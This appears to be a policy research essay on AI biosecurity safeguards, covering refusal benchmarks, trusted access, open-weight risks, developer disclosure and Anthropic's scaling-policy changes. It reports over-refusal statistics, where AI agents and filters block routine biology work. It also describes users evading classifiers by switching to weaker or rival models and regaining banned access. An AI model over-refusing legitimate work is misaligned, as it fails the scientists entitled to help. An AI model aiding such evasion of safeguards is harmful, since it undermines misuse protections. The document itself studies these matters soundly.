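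The benchmark also shows that an attacker would gain little by combining models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and using six models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues ran the same analysis on the four leading closed models they had retested in July. Together these answered around 60% of the hazardous prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of the answers, so among closed models too, what a determined user could get depended on the less strict ones.

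However, attackers don't always need to switch models. On one topic that SecureBio does not name, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. That topic also accounted for over 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models let through. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a shared definition of dangerous content so that attackers have fewer differences between companies to exploit, but they warn that uniform rules could give every company the same blind spot.

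### Changes after release

Three of the four retested models changed substantially within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Gemini's answer score hardly changed, which is the study's best evidence that a company can tighten its safeguards without turning away more honest users. In the first test, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from a block outside the model, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter.

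One of the four models' scores rose sharply and one did not change. If competition were steadily pushing every company to loosen its safeguards, all four should have fallen. The scores therefore don't look like a general decline, though four models over a few weeks are too little evidence to be sure.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts, about half the lowest score in the original study. Anthropic had released the model with safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1. A week later, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts, while its refusal score stayed near 99%.

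SecureBio traced the change to the blocks that Anthropic applies outside the model, and on 9 November Anthropic wrote that it had "continued to reduce false positives for our safety classifiers" since releasing Fable 5.1. The motive is less clear than the technical cause. Rivals' models answered nearly all such questions, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to improve. But in August it had described its broad filter as a starting point and promised to keep refining it, and it would have had good reason to do so even without competitors. Anthropic does not appear to have achieved the improvement by answering a larger number of hazardous requests, and Opus 5.5 still refused more than two in five harmless ones.

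Grok 4.7's refusal score, by contrast, fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, again because of a change in the outer filters. Its answer score was already about 97%, so xAI had little over-refusal to correct, and the small gain for honest users does less to justify the loss of protection. SecureBio gives no reason for the change, and the timing alone does not show that competition caused it.

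### What strict safeguards cost biologists

Tests with realistic research work suggest that over-refusal is a wider problem among developers than it appears from BioTIER's answer scores, which show it mainly in Anthropic's models. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. It tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it work as an agent.

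The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. In nearly every configuration, they refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This was a hard test, because the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to look ordinary. But the two refusal rates were also strongly correlated across configurations (0.91). Stricter systems mostly refused more tasks of both kinds and were not much better at telling them apart.

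Much of the over-refusal came from the outer filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%. LatchBio thinks the filters react more to a request's wording than to its biology, and legitimate papers about disease are full of words such as "pathogen". LatchBio later found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the purpose of a task. Grok's safeguards did not reduce its scores on LatchBio's other biology tests, whereas LatchBio reports that stricter refusals often reduce other models' scores. A developer might therefore reduce over-refusal by relying more on the model's judgement, though it would lose some protection if an attacker could persuade the model to comply.

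Biologists have complained about these refusals. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which helped LatchBio build its benchmark, wrote, "My daily experience is one of frustration." Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and diverted biology questions to an older model. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a scientist was considering cancelling a subscription after more than a year of refusals.

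Complaints show that biologists have a reason to switch, but there are no good figures on how many have done so. The loss may be small for a company whose customers are mostly programmers and office workers, but it would matter far more to one that wanted to sell to drug makers, as all three leading developers do.

### Trusted access

Trusted access lets a developer keep these customers without loosening the safeguards for everyone else. Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It vetted them by hand, checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had sound information security.

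OpenAI has since built several access schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" and offers a less restricted service to select institutions with contracts. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a scheme that covers OpenAI's mainline models and is open only to organisations. An applicant must prove its identity, show that the research fits its institutional mission and keep to the uses OpenAI approves, which can include vaccine development, genomics, clinical work and supervised teaching.

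The organisation must also maintain channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by its own staff, and have a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and must generally cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over a use that broke the terms. OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund.

OpenAI is more selective about who can use GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company launched it in April as a preview for selected enterprise customers with strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* says that the company may turn down even eligible institutions because the release is limited. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related programme for vetted developers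 and government partners working on defences against biological threats.

Anthropic's most capable models were unavailable to most professional biologists for longer. In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but researchers in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus-class models, a step below Fable. It had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

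That access now runs through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that vetted life scientists can apply for that model, which is the same as the public Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which could deter drug companies with secrets to protect. It is developing a system that would monitor data stored by the customer.

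Google has said less about who qualifies. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) promises trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. It mentions more than 15 partnerships over the previous year but sets out no eligibility rules. Google may also have needed a formal scheme less, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost all of BioTIER's harmless prompts anyway.

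These schemes fit BioTIER's middle tier well, because the right answer there depends on who is asking. They don't help a student or patient whose harmless question triggers a filter. Such people should not have to belong to an approved institution to get an answer, and only a more precise classifier can help them. The schemes' conditions are also easier for a large drug company to meet than for a small university laboratory. The scientist on OpenAI's forum argued that this adds another barrier for researchers in countries such as Brazil, who already have less access to software and laboratory supplies.

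Marshall and colleagues point out that vetted users can share their credentials, and that a company can verify a person's identity more easily than their intentions. Still, trusted access can reduce the competitive pressure to weaken public safeguards, because a company has less to gain by relaxing the rules for everyone once the best-paying biologists have separate access to the model.

### What remains once the weights are public

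Classifiers and account monitoring work only while requests pass through the developer's computers, so they don't cover a copy that someone has downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the developer can no longer update a filter, revoke access, see how people use the model or shut it down.

Users can also train away an open-weight model's refusals, so its refusal score applies only to the version its maker released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best score of the open models in the BioTIER study, and that was under half. A closed model with a poor score can improve within weeks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The maker of an open model can publish a better version, but the old one remains available.

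The danger depends heavily on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put the lag at around four months in July 2026. Zhang cites an older estimate from Epoch AI of six months to a year. Both estimates are for general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. If the lag in biology was also four months, an open model would have matched Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by about October.

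One direct comparison found almost no gap between open and closed models in biology. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested them on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. By Zhang's account, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A narrow gap on written questions may not carry over to laboratory work, and the closed models have improved a great deal since. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that open models are always far enough behind to be safe.

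OpenAI's attempt to make a copy of gpt-oss as harmful as possible is also the best-documented test for biological misuse by an open-weight developer. It is the right kind of test for a model that anyone can modify. The copy stayed below the High threshold, but OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights could still add some new capability for misuse. Comparable tests by the other leading makers of open models are much harder to find, though rivals have provided a little evidence. Anthropic tested a DeepSeek model in early 2025 and called it the most concerning it had examined, because it had few if any guardrails on sensitive biological questions. The model was not yet very capable in biology.

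Zhang argues that open-weight developers should also state in advance which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skill, money, organisation and time. A test that rules out danger from a lone amateur with a week provides little evidence about the danger from a funded group with a year.

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for open models because it leaves no separate filter for a user to switch off. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the content of BioTIER's top tier from training data. In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text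 about biological threats did not fully undo the filtering. Safeguards that developers add after the main training were more than ten times as easy to undo.

This evidence has two large limitations. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering means an attacker must bring more knowledge, but the model can still help them. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Frontier models learn from far more data and reason much better, so they may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

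Filtering also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage if it removes too much data, because the model becomes worse at legitimate biology. Restoring the missing knowledge for vetted users is harder than switching off a classifier for them. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists want stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in AI training. Such limits could reduce the disadvantage if they applied to every developer.

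### Does one unsafeguarded model make the others' safeguards pointless?

Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, published *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He argued that other developers would soon match the model, because Anthropic had no secret technique and rivals usually catch up within months, and that nothing obliged them to take the same precautions. He expected that someone would eventually publish an equally capable model that anyone could download, and that Anthropic's safeguards would not stop an attacker from using it.

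SecureBio similarly concludes from its scores that even the most robust safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose an attempted attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with the best open model and 6% with the best closed model if that had no safeguards. Perfect safeguards on the closed model then reduce the chance from 6% to 3%, because the attacker switches to the open one. They can't bring it down to 1%. When an open model becomes as good as the closed one, the chance returns to 6% and the safeguards no longer make any difference to an attacker who is willing to switch. (The percentages are invented.)

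In the same example, the strict company's safeguards halve the chance of success as long as there is a gap in capability, so "pointless" is too strong. BioTIER doesn't measure how large the real gap is, because it counts answers without checking whether they are correct. A model that answers nearly every hazardous question may get many of them wrong, and a novice would struggle to notice.

How long the lag between closed and open models offers protection depends on the attacker. A novice who wants to reproduce a known weapon needs a certain amount of help, and once open models can give it, further progress by closed models does not restore the protection. In May 2025, Anthropic thought it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 gave that much help. With a lag of four months to a year, open models would have reached the same level between September 2025 and May 2026. A skilled team trying to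 design something new would benefit from every improvement, so it has more reason to want the best model. Safeguards on the leading closed models therefore probably now do more against skilled teams than against novices, although developers designed most of them with novices in mind.

The largest open models need expensive hardware, and removing a model's trained refusals takes some skill. This should deter many of the same novices who lack practical laboratory skills, but these obstacles are likely to shrink. Once one person has modified a model, others can copy it, and an attacker can rent computers or use a service that runs the model for its customers.

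Some attackers will try a well-known product first, and the developer's monitoring may catch them before they think of switching. An impulsive attacker may give up after being refused. Nobody knows how common such people are, but the argument that attackers will turn to the developer with the weakest safeguards applies only to those who are informed and persistent.

Adler grants that few people want to kill others with biological weapons, and that access to laboratory materials may limit attackers more than knowledge does, but he doesn't find this reassuring enough to rely on. Neither point favors one side of the dispute, because both reduce the danger from the unsafeguarded model as well as the value of everyone else's safeguards.

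The strongest argument for strict safeguards on the leading models is probably that they give defenders time. If closed models can provide dangerous help four months before open models can, vetted laboratories have four months to use the new abilities while most attackers cannot. That is long enough to retrain a classifier or improve software for detecting outbreaks, but far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. The delay does little good unless defenders use it, so its value depends on biodefence programmes such as OpenAI's and Google's, and on protections that work whichever model an attacker has used, such as screening DNA orders.

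The argument that safeguards are pointless can also be self-fulfilling. A company that accepts it has a reason to drop its own safeguards, which would give attackers a more capable model to choose from and give the next company the same excuse. Some developers' policies already allow them to relax their requirements when rivals do less. An unsafeguarded model that trails the leading one by four months is a poor reason to do so, because removing the leading model's safeguards would give attackers its capabilities four months earlier.

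## What do competing developers disclose about biological risk, and when?

A company has to know what safeguards a rival uses before it can match them, or point to their weakness to excuse its own. Outside tests such as SecureBio's can measure how often a model refuses hazardous requests, but rivals, governments and customers depend on the developer to publish what it found before release and who has tried to misuse the model.

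### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose what its model can do, which safeguards it has, how well they work and what misuse it has found.

When a developer discloses capability results, governments and biosecurity researchers get early warning, and rivals with similar models learn that those models may need stronger safeguards. But an attacker could use the results to choose a model, and the developer may get a reputation for making dangerous products. Many results are also hard to interpret. In Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, readers could clearly interpret and compare only the results from question sets, which made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

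A description of the safeguards helps customers, critics who may notice a missing layer, and rivals who can copy the design. Attackers learn little from reading that a company uses classifiers, which they will encounter anyway, but a precise account of what a classifier blocks would help them much more.

Evidence of how well safeguards work is the most useful disclosure for the public but the riskiest to publish in full, because others can copy a successful attack from its description until the company fixes the flaw. A company can instead publish how often attacks succeed, or who found them, and keep the methods secret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) concluded from a report Anthropic published in August 2026 that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better than the company's other sources at finding new ways past its safeguards. This finding shows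 that Anthropic needs outside testers but reveals almost nothing an attacker could use.

Reports of misuse show other developers what to look for and governments what people are attempting. They can also expose innocent scientists, alert suspects to an investigation and embarrass the company whose model the suspects used.

### Two reasons for secrecy

Developers usually withhold biological information because it would help an attacker or a rival. Anthropic gave both reasons for removing some text from its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It said that publishing the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that the text was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify releasing it.

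A developer can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same passage. A detailed account of how a company trained its biological classifier could show an attacker where to look for gaps and save a rival months of work. The company could truthfully cite the danger even if it was mainly worried about the rival, and an outsider who hasn't read the passage cannot tell which concern mattered more. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also lists legal duties and personal privacy as possible reasons. In it, Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports and to aim for a brief justification, but warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level".

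Some omissions are easier to judge, such as the missing range of test scores that Ho and Berg criticised. The range is unlikely to have been left out because publishing it would be dangerous, and the reason may simply have been haste. The commercial argument for secrecy also seems weak for biological classifiers, because they attract so few customers that a company loses little by explaining them.

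An outside reviewer who has read the redacted text can determine whether a company was right to withhold it. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR everything it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR later read five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. These reviews concerned the behaviour of AI systems, but the same method would work for biology if the reviewer had the right expertise and could keep the material confidential.

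### The AI Lab Watch comparison

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. Three months earlier, AI companies were still arguing that their models were safe because they lacked such abilities. The case for safety now rested on safeguards, so outsiders needed evidence about them. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, compared what the four companies had published.

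| Company | Safeguards against misuse of its products | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outlined its use of classifiers, with the best evidence that they were robust | Named the kinds of thief it could stop, but excluded many insiders |
| OpenAI | Outlined a similar plan, with decent evidence | Called the risk sufficiently reduced, without naming the thieves it could stop |
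| Google DeepMind | Gave almost no information, and did not mention that classifiers blocked harmful answers | Named a security standard that it probably met, but that Stein-Perlman thought too low |
| xAI | Mentioned "filters" without explaining them | Said it could stop motivated thieves other than states, without evidence |

Stein-Perlman thought that even the two better companies had not fully argued that their models were safe. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests in a test, and 1% of them when testers tried to get around its refusals. Stein-Perlman doubted this result because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, but acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately chosen narrow safeguards that worked.

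The comparison is one critic's reading of public documents. It measures openness better than safety, since Google DeepMind may have had good classifiers that it didn't describe. But a government or customer choosing between the four companies had no way to know whether it did, and neither did a rival trying to judge whether its own safeguards were stricter than the industry's.

The gap has since narrowed somewhat. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under its safety framework, and xAI reported in its Grok 4.1 model card how often the model's filters missed restricted requests. Outsiders still have to guess at some later changes, such as the apparent tightening of Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters in mid-2026.

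Anthropic and OpenAI, the two more open companies, have disclosed more bad news over time. In June 2026, Anthropic's warning about what well-resourced attackers could do with an unprotected Mythos 5 was far more worrying than anything in the cards of early 2025. In November, SecureBio's report disclosed the fault in early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. However, in its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed no outside check on its conclusions about biological and chemical weapons, though it let outsiders examine some other dangers before release.

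### Models launched before their safety documents

A system card can influence the decision to use a model only if the developer publishes it by launch day. xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI did not announce until August 2025 that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. Until then, xAI had not told users that the model might help with biological weapons.

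Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google had been late to publish safety documentation. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the product to more subscribers. The first customers had access for three weeks before OpenAI warned, in that card, that its models were nearing its biological threshold. Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after opening the model to the public. It had labelled the launch "experimental", but the label did not limit what users could ask. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

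Late documents don't prove that safeguards were late, since a company may finish its tests and still need time to write them up. But competition makes the documents easy to postpone, because customers rarely notice a missing model card, whereas they notice a missing product immediately. Exempting "experimental" or "non-frontier" models adds to the problem, because the developer decides which models qualify.

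### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has supplemented its system cards with Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its public models and some internal ones together. Its policy calls for a new report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how a catastrophe might happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how effective they are. It must also estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from what the previous report described. This last requirement may be the most valuable, because it gives the company a regular occasion to admit that a safeguard did not work as described.

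Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the overall biological risk low but not negligible, and judged that its models did not reach the reworded threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic also estimated, in three steps, the chance that a well-resourced group would cause a catastrophe with a new weapon. According to Mowshowitz, the company gave each such group a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt and each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeded, it estimated a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody would release the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

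Multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500 for one group, and multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times as high and matches the same calculation for ten groups.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release, and warns against treating the top of such an uncertain range as an upper limit. He adds that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk to contain. The estimates are rough, but Anthropic published the separate steps, so critics can dispute each one, which a bare rating of "low" would not have allowed.

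The most damaging biological finding was the eleven-month gap in the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The gap was still open when the first Risk Report came out in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now admits it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in that report. Anthropic closed the gap in April but did not disclose it until the August report. Between April and August it launched Claude Fable 5, so customers and officials judged that launch without knowing that the company's biological safeguards had recently failed. A report every three to six months is too slow for disclosing such failures, even if the company needs a few weeks to investigate.

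Outside review is less regular than the reports. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model could therefore cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand a review, but had not done so for the August report when it came out. At least 200 employees see each report unredacted and can object if the public version hides too much, but they aren't independent of the company.

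Reviewers have examined parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which suggests that independent reviewers will disagree with Anthropic when they see reason to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and assesses the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to trust both parties on this. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, has also assessed a recent Risk Report.

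Anthropic also used one of its own models, with access to internal documents, to check the section on misbehaving AI for omissions. According to the model's review, as reported by The Next Web, Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The review provided a rare public example of excessive secrecy, although a company's own AI system is no substitute for an independent reviewer.

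In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. If their work extends to biology, the public could learn of the next gap without waiting for a Risk Report.

### Five cases of scientists using Claude

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). All the users had reached Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and some had concealed the purpose of their work.

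In the first case, a classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developers had set it up to use another company's model for the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

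The second case involved a researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with less strict safeguards. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited and mostly clerical help. The lighter safeguards let the researcher get some help, but much less than a frontier model could have given.

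Claude Opus 5 was far more useful in the third case, where it drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which have both medical and dangerous uses. Both researchers worked under state-supported programmes, and one told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, since they target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

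Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and details of the agents and techniques. It does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and said that identifying them could expose them to harm. Privacy is a good reason to withhold this information, but without it, nobody outside the company can check whether Anthropic interpreted the evidence correctly.

The experts who commented were cautious. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), an article published the same day, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are present-day health threats, and armed forces, including those of the United States, study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications,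 funding and institutions before drawing a conclusion. The researchers could have hidden from Anthropic because they worked for a secret programme, or because they were ordinary scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers.

Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers with dual-use projects routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. As Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say how many of the others had notable potential for misuse, which is the number a policymaker would most want.

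The report also supports policies that suit Anthropic. It concludes that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, and that they need to retain some user data to detect misuse. Anthropic was already building a trusted-user programme and was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. WDBO notes that the report came two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a resignation over AI safety. These interests are a reason to want independent checks of the report's cases, but they don't make the cases untrue.

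Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence of this kind publicly. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also describes the report as the industry's first known admission. At least one rival probably has relevant information, since Anthropic said it had shared the findings of the chikungunya investigation with the AI companies affected. Anthropic has not named the model that received the requests Claude refused, or said whether that model answered them. An account from the model's developer would be direct evidence of whether Claude's refusals stopped the work or moved it to a competitor.

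### Is openness rewarded or punished?

Specialists have mostly responded favorably to Anthropic's disclosures. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the five cases and publishing them. The August report slightly improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it described, but he would not have expected the company to reveal them all.

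The Washington Examiner wrote that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons", which goes well beyond what the company reported. Axios covered the August report in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), although The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misbehaving AI mainly because it was less certain. The biological gap received less attention, so in that case Anthropic may have escaped some of the criticism it had invited.

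Politicians can also use a company's honesty against it. After Anthropic answered questions about AI systems that had attacked real computer networks during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that what the company had disclosed was "troubling on its own terms". The office noted that Anthropic had begun reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and took this as a sign that Anthropic would not have found the problem alone. The criticism is fair, but the same dates also suggest that OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for the same fault and find it. Anthropic has said it published the contractor gap partly because it hoped other developers would check for gaps of their own.

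Readers who compare developers only by the failures they report will tend to favour a company that never looked for any. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all developers have a serious gap in their biological safeguards. Company A searches, finds its gap, closes it and reports it. Company B publishes nothing. There is an even chance that B searched, and if it had, it would have found, closed and reported any gap too. B would then publish nothing in three cases out of four, and in one of those three it would have an open gap because it never searched. B therefore has a one-in-three chance of having an open gap, even though only A has reported a failure.

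The calculation makes A look slightly better than it should, because finding one gap is a reason to suspect others, as Anthropic acknowledged. It also assumes that B would be honest. Without that assumption, B's silence is even less reassuring.

A warning about a dangerous capability also advertises the model, because a model that could help a skilled biologist cause terrible harm can probably help a drug company with useful work. Amodei complains that Anthropic is accused of hype when it informs the public about risks. Admitting that a filter was off for eleven months brings no such commercial benefit. Competition should therefore encourage companies to publish what their models can do and discourage them from publishing how well their safeguards work.

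There is no good evidence that Anthropic has lost customers over its disclosures, so disclosure may hurt business less than companies fear. Publishing would still be easier if every company had to do it. Anthropic (2026) has proposed requiring developers to publish summaries of their test results, a system card with each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. A requirement to report failed safeguards would work only if companies also had to search for failures, because otherwise they could most easily avoid reporting any by not looking for them.

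## What do the developers' own policies say about rivals that do less?

In 2024 the leading developers promised, in effect, to keep their safeguards even if a rival's were weak. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

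According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The UK government presented the commitment not to develop or deploy as a step for extreme cases. That commitment has no exception for a company whose rivals do less.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds and faces no penalty for breaking the promise. Mistral's models refused only 9–10% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark, which is consistent with the promise if Mistral considers the models too weak to be dangerous. The promise also doesn't define a model's risk. It could mean all the harm the model could do, or only its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what rivals' models already make possible. The policies' competitor clauses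 mostly depend on that distinction.

### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic had already made a stricter promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for the safety measures it had ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It explicitly excluded other companies' language models from that comparison because including them could start a race to the bottom. Under the policy, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose a catastrophic risk just because a rival's model already did.

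Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for a situation of "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publicly explain why as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor biological safeguards would not have come close to meeting this test.

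In October 2024, Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy. It applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

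The footnote reversed Anthropic's reasoning from 2023 by allowing that a rival's dangerous model could justify one at Anthropic. The exception no longer required an imminent catastrophe or prior consultation with governments. Anthropic placed it under a sentence about how the company approves policy changes, where few readers would look for a condition on the main promise.

The main text remained strict. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025 and included the disputed change to the security standard, Anthropic still described what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use a faster substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as switching to a less capable model for one subject. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any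 equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

Anthropic is not known to have used the footnote. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 that month, although some rivals had published much less about their safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version has no such general commitment.

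Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its main example was biology, where neither quick tests nor slower studies had settled how dangerous its models were. This uncertainty was enough to justify precautions at one company, but it was a weak argument for asking every other company to act. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation, and the third was that no company acting alone could meet some of the requirements for future models.

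For the last point, Anthropic cited RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

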